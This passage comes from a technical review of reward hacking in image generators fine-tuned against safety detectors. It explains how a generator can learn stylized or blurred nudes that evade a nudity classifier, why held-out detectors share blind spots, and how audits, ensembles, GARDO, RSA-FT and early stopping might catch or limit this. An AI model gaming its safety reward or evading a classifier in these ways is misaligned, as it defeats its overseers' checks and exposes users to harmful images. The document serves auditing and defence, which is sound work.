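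Some evasion is still possible with a frozen generator. The penalty for moving away from the original picture favours the smallest change that lowers the harm score, which might leave a body partly visible or blurred. Because the generator is frozen, reviewers could easily recover the original picture by switching the policy off and reusing the same starting noise. They could then compare the two versions to see whether the policy had removed the harmful content or only made it harder to detect.

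### Why a second detector may miss the same pictures

A held-out detector helps only if it catches pictures that the training detector misses. Suppose that each of two detectors misses a share $p$ of harmful pictures, and that their misses have correlation $\rho$. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

If two detectors each miss 10% of harmful pictures and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.53, 5.8% get past both, so the second detector misses 58% of the harmful pictures that the first one missed. After a generator is fine-tuned with the first detector as its reward, most of the harmful pictures it still makes may be ones that detector misses, so the 58% is far more relevant than the second detector's usual 10% miss rate.

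The correlation of 0.53 comes from *Hidden Clones* (2026), which compared the errors of 17 vision-language models on the same questions. It is the average for pairs of models from different families; pairs from the same family averaged 0.67. The paper estimates that the 17 models together had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. The study measured question answering, so the correlation between nudity detectors could be higher or lower.

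Language models also tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of tests and 42% on another. Both rates were about twice the rate expected by chance, or more. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models. A developer who picks the most accurate second detector may therefore gain less independence than expected.

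Q16 and the Stable Diffusion safety checker both use CLIP, so a picture whose CLIP embedding doesn't capture the harmful content could escape both. NudeNet works differently, so it is a more independent check to use alongside Q16, although the two also detect different harms. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* used CLIP for the prompt-match score and as the basis for the aesthetic score, so Q16 shared a component with those parts of the reward even though it was outside the safety signal.

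*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance* found a correlation of 0.943 between GPT-4o's and Q16's average safety scores across different models and settings. This doesn't show that the two detectors agree about individual pictures, because both averages will tend to improve as a safety method becomes stronger, even if the detectors miss different pictures. To measure shared errors, researchers would need human labels for each picture.

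Another option is to count a picture as harmful if either of two detectors flags it. *SHIFT* (2026) does this with Q16 and nine NudeNet classes. This catches more harmful pictures than either detector alone, but it also includes the false alarms from both and still misses any harmful picture that neither detector flags.

### Vision-language models as judges

Researchers increasingly ask a vision-language model to grade the pictures. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B to label pictures as safe, partial violation, full violation or not relevant. The "not relevant" label covers both collapsed images and clear pictures unrelated to the harm, such as a landscape generated from a nudity prompt.

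Kil and colleagues also ran NudeNet on the same pictures. On 79 prompts designed to bring nudity back, NudeNet flagged 8.9% of the pictures from each of two safety methods, RECE and SAFREE, so its count didn't distinguish between them. But the judge labelled 45.6% of RECE's pictures not relevant, meaning they had lost their connection to the subject, compared with 5.1% of SAFREE's.

The judge may also have found violations that NudeNet missed. On 151 other prompts, NudeNet flagged 9 pictures from a combination of SAFREE and another steering method, while the judge labelled 39 as full violations. At least 30 pictures therefore passed NudeNet but not the judge. Neither steering method trains the generator, so these pictures would be evidence of a blind spot in NudeNet rather than of gaming. Some may be false alarms by the judge. Kil and colleagues also set NudeNet's threshold at 0.8, higher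 than usual, which would make it flag fewer pictures.

A comparison with people suggests that the judge raises many false alarms. Twenty annotators labelled pictures for eight kinds of harm, and Kil and colleagues kept the 328 pictures with at least three votes. When the safe and partial labels were merged, the judge agreed with the majority on 82.6% of these pictures, with agreement ranging from 93.0% for sexual content to 70.0% for harassment. It labelled 32 of the 34 pictures that people considered full violations correctly, but it also gave that label to 53 others. Because the sample included only 34 full violations, the judge's true miss rate could be as high as 20%.

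*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the majority view of three experts in 84.2% of 120 cases when judging whether a picture complied with a user's list of banned content. Here too, the model tended to flag ambiguous pictures that people accepted. This tendency is useful in an audit, where people can discard the false alarms, but it would distort a reward.

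Kil and colleagues also tested their judge on 672 pairs of pictures, asking it which picture in each pair was safer. When it chose one, it was right 94.7% of the time, but it called a tie in more than half of all pairs. A safety reward depends on such comparisons, so a good judge of single pictures may still be a poor source of rewards. Once a developer uses the judge as a reward, its grades are no longer an independent check on the generator trained with it.

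Whether *ASCG* worked also depends largely on whether partial nudity is acceptable. NudeNet flagged 69.6% of the pictures made with it on the 79 prompts, slightly more than for the unmodified generator. With Qwen3-VL as the judge, full violations fell from 74.7% to 8.9%, while partial violations rose from 10.1% to 44.3%. Qwen3-VL's figures also vary between experiments. Kil and colleagues found only 50.6% full violations for the same unmodified generator and prompts.

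A poor detector can still have high overall accuracy. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), two researchers labelled 2,250 generated pictures and discarded those on which they disagreed. Of the 1,992 left, 1,697 were safe, so a program that called every picture safe would have matched 85.2% of the labels. The Stable Diffusion safety checker matched 80.2% and a second detector 74.3%. The useful figure for detecting evasion is the share of pictures people judge harmful that the detector misses.

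### Auditing the pictures that passed

Han and colleagues inspected only flagged pictures. An audit for evasion has to sample the pictures that passed.

Suppose a fine-tuned generator produces 1,000 pictures for risky prompts and the detector flags 20, so the developer reports a harmful share of 2%. Reviewers then check a random 300 of the 980 pictures that passed and find that 12, or 4%, are harmful. At that rate, the detector missed about 39 harmful pictures among the 980. If the 20 flagged pictures are all harmful too, the true share is about 5.9%.

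Chance affects the sample, so the estimate needs a confidence interval. With $\hat p=0.04$, $n=300$ and $z=1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

or 2.3% to 6.9%. That corresponds to between 23 and 67 missed pictures among the 980. Even the lower figure exceeds the number flagged.

Even if the reviewers had found nothing, some harmful pictures could still have passed. When a share $p$ of pictures is harmful, the probability of finding none in $n$ random picks is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $p\approx 3/n$, so finding none in 300 pictures gives a 95% upper bound of about 1%, or about 10 of the 980. For a bound of 0.1%, reviewers would have to find none in about 3,000 pictures.

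A held-out detector can make the estimate more precise for the same amount of reviewing. Suppose it flags 60 of the 980 passed pictures. Reviewers check all 60 and find 24 harmful ones, then check a random 240 of the other 920 and find 4. The estimate is again 39 missed pictures, with 24 found directly and about 15 inferred from the random sample, but the interval narrows to between 30 and 63. Reviewers still need the random sample because it is the only way to find harmful pictures that both detectors missed.

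These results can't show gaming unless the developer repeats the audit on the generator as it was before fine-tuning. Suppose the detector flagged 600 of that model's 1,000 pictures, and reviewers found 12 harmful ones in a random 300 of the 400 that passed. The harmful share of passed pictures is 4% both before and after fine-tuning, but many more pictures pass afterwards, so the estimated number of missed harmful pictures rises from 16 to 39 per 1,000. The intervals for these estimates, 9 to 27 and 23 to 67, overlap slightly, so an increase is likely, but a larger sample would be better.

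### Reviewers make mistakes and disagree

When harmful pictures are rare, even a few false alarms by reviewers can distort the estimated rate. If reviewers marked 12 of 300 pictures as harmful, the apparent rate would be 4%. But if they had caught every harmful picture and wrongly marked 2% of the harmless ones, the true rate would be about 2%. A second reviewer should therefore check every picture that the first marks as harmful, along with some of the others.

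Reviewers should not know which model made a picture. In *SHIFT*, two annotators checked 120 pictures per concept for an unwanted object without knowing whether the generator had been steered. The same precaution would work for nudity, with pictures from before and after fine-tuning mixed together.

Reviewers will still disagree in good faith about some pictures. The two annotators in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reached a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two people, of 0.786 on safe and unsafe pictures, while those in *Image-Perfect Imperfections* reached 0.633. Discarding disputed pictures, as the second study did, is risky in an audit for evasion, because a half-abstract nude is the kind of picture reviewers disagree about. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) removed ambiguous cases after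 a pilot study, but its 50 participants still reached only 0.462 on Fleiss' kappa, a related measure.

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people of different ages, genders and ethnic groups rate 1,000 prompt-picture pairs, chosen largely because earlier raters had disagreed about them. Agreement was low, at 0.24. Women tended to give higher harm ratings than men, and Black raters higher ones than white raters. A small team of similar reviewers may therefore agree with one another and still misjudge how other people would see the pictures.

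An audit can report this uncertainty by giving a range of estimates. Suppose three people review each of the 300 pictures, and 20 pictures get at least one "harmful" vote, 12 get at least two, and 7 get all three. The estimated number of harmful pictures among the 980 that passed is then 65, 39 or 23, depending on how many votes are required. An "unsure" option, which Rastogi and colleagues offered, also helps when blur makes a picture hard to judge.

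Looking at such pictures can be distressing. Rastogi and colleagues first showed raters only the prompt and let them decide whether to see the picture or skip it. They also encouraged breaks and pointed raters to mental-health resources. Kil and colleagues warned their annotators about the content and let them stop at any time. But if many people skip the worst pictures, the audit will undercount harm, so auditors should report the number of skipped pictures with the result.

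Human ratings cost a modest amount. Participants in the study by Rastogi and colleagues rated about 50 pictures each, took 37 minutes on average and received $22.50. At that rate, three opinions on each of 300 pictures would take about 11 hours of work and cost about $405, not counting platform fees or the time to prepare the study.

### Warning signs during training

Full audits are too slow to repeat after every training round, so developers need quicker measurements to help them decide when to run one. Researchers have tested some of these measurements, but no study found so far has tested whether any of them predicts evasive images in a generator trained on a safety reward.

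| Sign | What it may indicate | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| The training detector's score falls but a held-out detector's score does not | Evasion, or a difference in what the detectors cover | Proposed |
| The probe misses more of what the full detectors flag | Exploitation of the probe | Measured once; its link to human judgement is untested |
| Sharpness falls | Collapse or blurred evasive images | Tested for heavy blur from a filter; proposed for training |
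| Bright blotches and distorted colours appear | Early collapse | Proposed; a classifier has learned from simulated examples |
| Paintings and cartoons become more common | Evasion through style | Proposed |
| People vanish from the pictures | Substitution or collapse | A judge's label tested against people; proposed for training |

The sharpness test comes from *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of user prompts and pictures. Stable Diffusion's safety filter had blurred some of the pictures, and the researchers identified them with an edge detector. On 50,000 randomly chosen pictures, it found all the blurred ones with no false alarms. That blur was strong and uniform, so a generator that learned to soften only part of a body could escape the test. Soft backgrounds can also be a harmless style choice.

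To detect colour damage, *ASCG* trained a classifier on pictures of clothed people with added noisy patches, shifted colours and neon blotches. It used these defects because strong steering often causes them before a picture collapses completely. The classifier helps steer the generator, and the paper does not report how accurate it is as a damage detector.

The disappearance of people from the generated images is the easiest sign to measure reliably. In the human comparison by Kil and colleagues, human raters labeled 83 images not relevant. Qwen3-VL gave 79 of them the same label and never applied it wrongly. If the label became more frequent during training, that would show that the generator was avoiding the subject. The label would not help detect evasion, because an evasive image still shows the subject.

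Disagreement between detectors is more relevant to detecting evasion, but it can have other causes. NudeNet and Q16 may have ranked the two versions of *SafeDiffusion-R1* differently because the versions differed in harms that only one of the detectors covers. A rising NudeNet score can also come from false alarms like those in *VisualErase*. When two detectors disagree, the practical response is to send the disputed pictures to reviewers.

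### What developers disclose

Research papers usually name their detectors, so readers can check whether a test reused the training detector. This is harder to check for commercial generators, because none of the system cards found so far (the safety documents developers publish with their models) makes clear whether the detectors used in training differ from those used in evaluation.

A useful disclosure would name the detectors used for the reward, the evaluation and the output filter, list any components they share, and give their versions and thresholds. These can vary even within one paper, as they did for NudeNet in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*. The developer should also report how many of the pictures that passed were reviewed by people and how many of those the reviewers found harmful, along with the same two numbers for the generator before safety training.

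## Countermeasures tested on other image rewards

Most controlled experiments on reward hacking in image generators use rewards for beauty, human preference or prompt match. Some countermeasures developed for those rewards could also help with a safety reward. They may not, mainly because hacking a beauty reward tends to damage the image visibly, whereas an image that evades a safety classifier can be well made. Of the countermeasures below, only combinations of detectors are reported here with a test on a safety reward, although someone may have tested the others elsewhere.

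### Noise that raised a preference score

In an early example, a 2024 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, ReFL achieved the highest ImageReward score but produced over-detailed, noisy pictures, and human raters ranked it fourth of five methods. A separate aesthetic score still rose slightly, from 5.78 to 5.85, so this second automatic score did not reveal that people disliked the result.

One method produced grainier and less realistic pictures when the ordinary denoising training was left out, though this is shown only in sample images. The same training would probably protect a generator from collapse under a safety reward. But it uses captioned web pictures, which include nudes, and unless a developer filtered those out first, the training would partly restore what the safety reward suppresses. It would also do little against images that evade the classifier but are already well drawn.

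### A penalty for visible artifacts

The most systematic comparison so far is *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026. It fine-tuned the generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards. The first was HPS, which predicts which pictures people prefer. The second used Grounding DINO, an object detector, to look for the things the prompt names. The third was ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge how well an image matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

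Training with HPS led to glaring, oversaturated colours, and several of the measures collapsed soon after step 1,200. Grounding DINO and ORM led to plain scenes with the object in the middle, and scores for beauty and human preference fell. With all four rewards, the generators also produced malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

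To find out why training did not remove these defects, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompts, one with visible artifacts and one without. A useful reward should score the clean picture higher. HPS did so in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance, and ImageReward did best among the existing rewards, at 68%. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both pictures the same score in about 70% of pairs.

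The proposed remedy, ArtifactReward, asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of the answer "no", relative to "yes" and "no" together:

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

The model's weights stay fixed, and only the wording of the question changes. A program starts with a simple question, collects pictures that the model misjudges, and has a language model analyse the errors and rewrite the question. It keeps the versions that best separate clean from damaged pictures and repeats the process, which needed only about 200 labelled pictures. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 80% of the pairs, but it is unclear whether those pairs were separate from the pictures used to tune the question.

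The researchers then added ArtifactReward to each training reward. The table gives GPT-4o's realism ratings for the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro on prompts that require general knowledge.

| Training reward | Small model: reward alone | Small model: with ArtifactReward | Large model: reward alone | Large model: with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
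| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case, but it reduced beauty somewhat when the reward included HPS. The table also shows less damage from hacking than the sample pictures suggest. Even without ArtifactReward, every reward improved realism in the small model, and only HPS and Grounding DINO lowered it in the large model. GPT-4o graded the pictures, so the grades don't show how much better people would find them.

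With a safety reward, an artifact penalty could catch brown smears and distorted bodies. It would pass a well-made image that evades the classifier, or a picture of a mountain lake generated for an unrelated prompt, because neither has visual flaws. One version of the optimized question includes the instruction "Disregard any deliberate artistic styles", which is sensible for judging realism but exempts the stylized nudes that a nudity detector is likely to miss.

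The penalty could even make evasion more common. In the theory's invented example, the detector scores the safe substitute only 0.05 lower than the stylized nude. If generated clothes have slight flaws more often than bare skin does, ArtifactReward might score the nude 0.05 higher. With equal weights, this would cancel the safe substitute's advantage on the detector, just as a reward for prompt match can.

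### GARDO: a penalty for suspicious pictures only

A KL penalty limits hacking by keeping the generator close to the reference model, but it also slows learning. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *GARDO* that only pictures with a misleadingly high reward need the penalty. Their method builds on GRPO.

To find suspicious pictures, GARDO compares the training reward with two other reward models, ImageReward and an aesthetic score. For each of the three, it computes a picture's win rate $w$, which is the share of the batch that the picture beats. The picture's uncertainty is

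$$U=w_{\text{training}}-\tfrac12\,(w_{\text{aesthetic}}+w_{\text{ImageReward}}).$$

A picture that beats 90% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% on each of the other rewards has an uncertainty of 0.7. At first, the KL penalty applies only to the 10% of pictures with the highest uncertainty. That share grows by a tenth when average uncertainty rises above the highest of 20 recent measurements, and shrinks by a tenth when the average falls below the lowest of them.

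GARDO also replaces the reference model during training. The current generator becomes the new reference whenever it has moved a set distance from the old one, or after 100 updates at the latest. The penalty then limits sudden changes without holding the generator to its original level of skill.

A third component encourages variety. The program turns each picture into an embedding with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, and measures the distance $d$ to the most similar picture in the group. If the picture's advantage is positive, the program multiplies it by $d$. Unusual pictures therefore have more influence on the update, but only if they scored well.

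He et al. fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks, writing legible text (600 steps) and drawing the requested objects in the right number, colour and position (2,000 steps). Neither the reward nor the gate used HPSv3, a newer model of human preference.

| Training | Text: task score | Text: HPSv3 | Objects: task score | Objects: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
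| GRPO without a penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| With a KL penalty on every picture as well | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

Without a penalty, the generator learned both tasks but drew noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds. With GARDO, it learned them about as well and avoided most of the decline in HPSv3. The ordinary KL penalty kept HPSv3 higher but lowered scores on the two tasks by 6 and 14 points. On the object task, the HPSv3 score with GARDO still ended below the original model's, so GARDO reduced the hacking without fully removing it. Two of the paper's "unseen" measures are the models that control the gate, which makes the other evidence weaker than it looks. The paper reports no human ratings.

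For a safety reward, the gate could compare the training detector with other detectors. If NudeNet ranked a picture safer than 80% of the batch while two others ranked it safer than only 30%, the gate would flag it. The published version uses beauty and preference models instead, so it would probably not flag an attractive painted nude.

The bigger problem is that when the gate finds such a picture, the KL penalty pulls its probability back towards that of the reference model, which is the original generator and already produces harmful content. If that model draws stylized nudes 6% of the time, the penalty can stop them from becoming much more common, but it won't push them below that rate. Withholding the reward from pictures on which the detectors disagree, or sending those pictures to human reviewers, would make more sense, though neither proposal has been tested.

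Replacing the reference model carries a different risk. Suppose each round of training reaches the KL optimum before the reference changes. The factor $e^{-s/\beta}$ then applies again in every round, so after $n$ rounds

$$p_n(x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{-ns(x)/\beta}.$$

This is the result of a single round with the weaker penalty $\beta/n$, so five rounds at $\beta=0.1$ are equivalent to one at 0.02. In the invented example, this reduces the harmful share from 48% to 11% if the detector rates the safe substitutes as slightly less harmful than the stylized nudes, but raises it from 71% to 95% if the detector rates them as more harmful. GARDO changes its reference much sooner and penalizes only some pictures, so the calculation shows only the direction of the risk.

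The variety bonus could also backfire. In the earlier group of 16 pictures, one safe picture had an advantage of 2.73 and one stylized nude had an advantage of 2.56. If their distances to the nearest picture were 0.2 and 0.3, the adjusted advantages would be 0.55 and 0.77, so the nude would influence training more than the safe picture.

Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation is the simplest change in the table and may carry over best. In an evenly split group, safe pictures and stylized nudes whose harm scores differ by 0.05 would then have advantages of +0.025 and −0.025, instead of about +1 and −1. Groups that contain plainly explicit pictures would dominate the training, as they should. The generator would still learn from a wrong ranking, but more slowly. The gain on HPSv3 was small in both of GARDO's tasks.

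### RSA-FT: training on a smoothed reward

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, a 2026 conference paper, treats reward hacking as an adversarial attack by the generator's training on the reward model. When a tiny change to a picture can raise the reward a lot, gradient-based training may learn that change instead of improving the picture. The paper's method, RSA-FT, therefore values each picture by the lowest reward in its immediate neighbourhood:

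$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}r(x+\delta).$$

Searching the whole neighbourhood would take too long, so the program takes one step of length $\rho$ in the direction in which the reward $r$ falls fastest:

$$\delta=-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}.$$

The program also moves the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward most. It then computes the training gradient with both changes in place and applies it to the original weights. The reward model does not need retraining.

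The researchers tested the underlying idea by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 as the reward. As the reward became more sensitive to small changes in the images, two other preference scores tended to fall, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. Both correlations come from the same training run, so they do not prove that the increased sensitivity caused the decline.

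RSA-FT helped most with AlignProp, a gradient method similar to DRaFT. On one set of test prompts, AlignProp alone raised the HPSv2.1 score from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With RSA-FT, HPSv2.1 was 32.02 and PickScore was 21.53. Three other methods had not lowered PickScore on these prompts, and adding RSA-FT raised it by only 0.01 to 0.24. The paper also includes a comparison by 17 human raters, but describes it as supporting evidence that is too small for firm conclusions.

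The paper mentions rewards from NSFW classifiers but puts them outside its scope. For a detector's harm score $s$, the smoothed safety reward would be

$$\tilde r(x)=-\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}s(x+\delta),$$

so a picture would count as safe only if all its close neighbours did too. This could work against invisible patterns, which often depend on precise pixel values. If a tiny change makes the detector recognize the nude again, the pattern no longer pays.

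The size of the neighbourhood would need testing. RSA-FT worked best with $\rho=0.01$, which limits the total length of the change over the whole picture. Spread evenly over the 786,432 colour values of a 512-by-512 picture, that allows a change of about 0.00001 to each value. The attacks by Qu and colleagues on nudity detectors changed each pixel by up to 0.01, several hundred times more if both papers use the same colour scale. A much larger $\rho$ might cover such attacks, but it could also find a high harm score near almost every harmless picture, and the reward would then barely distinguish harmless pictures from harmful ones.

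Smoothing would not help with an oil painting or an unusual crop. Changes this small do not alter the style of a painted nude, so if the detector misses nudity throughout that style, it will also miss it in the altered images. RSA-FT also requires the detector's gradient, whereas the reinforcement learning that Han and colleagues used with NudeNet needs only scores. The RSA-FT paper leaves that type of training to future work.

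### Combining several detectors

A picture that exploits one detector's errors may not get past another. Judging by its title, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supports this idea with evidence from language models. For images, combining HPS and Grounding DINO in the January 2026 experiments gave steadier improvements than using either alone, but the colours remained oversaturated and malformed objects still appeared. Neither model could reliably detect the malformations, so adding their scores did not help with them.

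Combining rewards can also help when they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues found that training on human preference alone made skin tones in the pictures less varied. When they also rewarded varied skin tones and correct objects, skin tones became more varied than in the original model's pictures, and ImageReward fell only from 0.78 to 0.70. But He and colleagues found that adding two beauty and preference scores to the reward for legible text made the generator learn the text task much more slowly.

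Safety researchers have already combined detectors. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* averaged scores from NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation model, and one version of *SafeDiffusion-R1* added a penalty from LLaVA to a CLIP-based reward. The LLaVA penalty lowered NudeNet's score, but neither experiment had people compare the number of evasive images after training with one detector and with two, which would show whether combining detectors reduces gaming.

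Averaging the detectors' harm scores lets a very low score from one detector offset a high score from another. Taking the highest score prevents this but also keeps every detector's false alarms. Suppose that in the invented example a second detector scores half of the stylized nudes 0.60 and misses the other half, which NudeNet also misses. Using the highest score with $\beta=0.1$ then reduces the evasive share from 48% to about 31%. The stylized nudes that both detectors miss make up nearly all of the remaining harm.

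Adding one detector that handles paintings well would therefore help more than adding three that share NudeNet's weakness. A developer with three good detectors should probably keep one out of training and use it as a check.

### Retraining the detector on new pictures

A fixed detector can't learn from the pictures that get past it, so one remedy is to pause the fine-tuning regularly, have people label some of the generator's newest pictures, and retrain the detector on them before continuing. The closest evidence again comes from language models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated several such rounds, with a more trusted model in place of human judges. Over-optimization decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

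Another version needs no new human labels. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), a second network learns to distinguish music in the training data from music that the current generator has just made. The generator earns extra reward when its music resembles the data. The constant changes in the reward destabilize training, so the researchers control how often the second network learns, starting with one update for every five of the generator's.

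*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) also uses an adversarial reward. Its method won 70% of head-to-head comparisons on image quality when training involved PickScore, and 85.3% on beauty when training involved a reward for legible text. Some bias from the original rewards remained, with small losses in quality or beauty depending on the reward.

These adversarial methods test whether a sample looks like real data, so a realistic nude would pass. For a safety reward, the second network would have to compare the generator's images with images that people had checked for harmful content. Even then, it might learn an irrelevant difference between the two sets, such as sharpness or lighting. Human labels identify harmful images directly, so they are probably worth the extra cost.

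PerspectiveVision, the detector from *UnsafeBench*, had an advantage on pictures from its training sources. A detector retrained on one generator's output may likewise become good at judging that generator, which is enough for a training reward. The advantage may fade as the generator changes, so the labelling would have to continue.

Five rounds would cost roughly $2,000, based on the earlier estimate of about $405 for three opinions on each of 300 pictures. But random samples would yield few training examples. If 4% of the passed pictures are harmful, a sample of 300 would contain only about 12 of them. Reviewing pictures flagged by a second detector would yield more, but it would add only the kinds of examples that the second detector can already recognize. A mixture of both samples seems sensible.

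Developers could also train the generator only on pictures made in advance, which people could check in full once before training. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes a method called GDRO that trains this way. It has much the same strengths and weaknesses as the fixed preference data of Diffusion-DPO.

### Stopping early

Hacking often gets worse as training continues, so the easiest countermeasure is to stop training early. Black and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no general-purpose method for preventing over-optimization existed, and cited evidence that KL penalties may achieve no more than early stopping. Their method and AlignProp both relied on early stopping. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that this doesn't scale well, because someone has to inspect the pictures during training. It proposes plotting the training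 reward against rewards not used in training. If those other rewards fall, or rise only slowly, while the training reward climbs, the generator is probably over-optimizing.

*DiT-Air* (2025) found that HPSv2 occasionally gave very high scores to poor pictures, so it stopped training early. It reports fewer malformed objects but does not compare the result with a longer run. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) tracked other measures while training on an aesthetic score. With the paper's own method, those measures held up well until the aesthetic score reached about 7, then declined slightly.

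Stopping rules can also be automatic. *EvalStop* (2026) stops language-model training when scores on separate evaluations deteriorate. In simulations that mixed hacked and healthy runs, it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones, but the researchers have not yet tested it on real training data. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a cautious stopping rule for small simulated environments. In every test, the rule prevented the true reward from declining, but training ended with an average of 10% to 44% less reward than it could have achieved.

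With a safety reward, a developer could stop training when the harm score from a held-out detector stops falling. This would work well against collapse if the developer also tracked how well pictures match harmless prompts. How much it helps against evasion depends on how the training detector ranks the pictures it passes. In the invented example, weakening the penalty has a similar effect to training for longer. If the detector ranks the safe substitutes as slightly safer, stopping early loses much of the improvement. With the opposite ranking, stopping at the best moment would still leave about seven harmful pictures in ten.

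The held-out detector can distinguish these cases only if it detects the stylized nudes. Using its scores to pick the best of many saved versions also favours versions that happen to exploit its errors. This effect is much weaker than in training, but the final safety test should still use another detector or, preferably, people.

### Starting from a safer reference model

The KL penalty pulls the generator toward unsafe images only because the reference model is unsafe. Before training with the safety reward, a developer could fine-tune the generator on risky prompts paired with safe pictures that people have checked, and use the resulting model as the reference.

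Suppose this model answers the prompt in the invented example with 80% safe substitutes, 19% plainly explicit pictures and 1% stylized nudes. With the original detector scores and $\beta=0.1$, the evasive share after fine-tuning would be under 1%, compared with 48% in the earlier calculation. If the detector ranked the nudes as slightly safer than the substitutes, the share would still be only about 2%, compared with 71%. The penalty now helps the developer, because moving away from the reference model means giving up safe pictures. However, it would have to stay fairly strong, since at $\beta=0.01$ and with the unfavourable ranking, about 65% of the output would be evasive again.

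None of the experiments discussed here tests this arrangement. It would also conflict with GARDO, which replaces the reference during training, because each replacement weakens the pull towards the pictures that people checked. A developer who wants faster learning on harmless prompts could replace the reference for those prompts and keep the original safe reference for risky ones.
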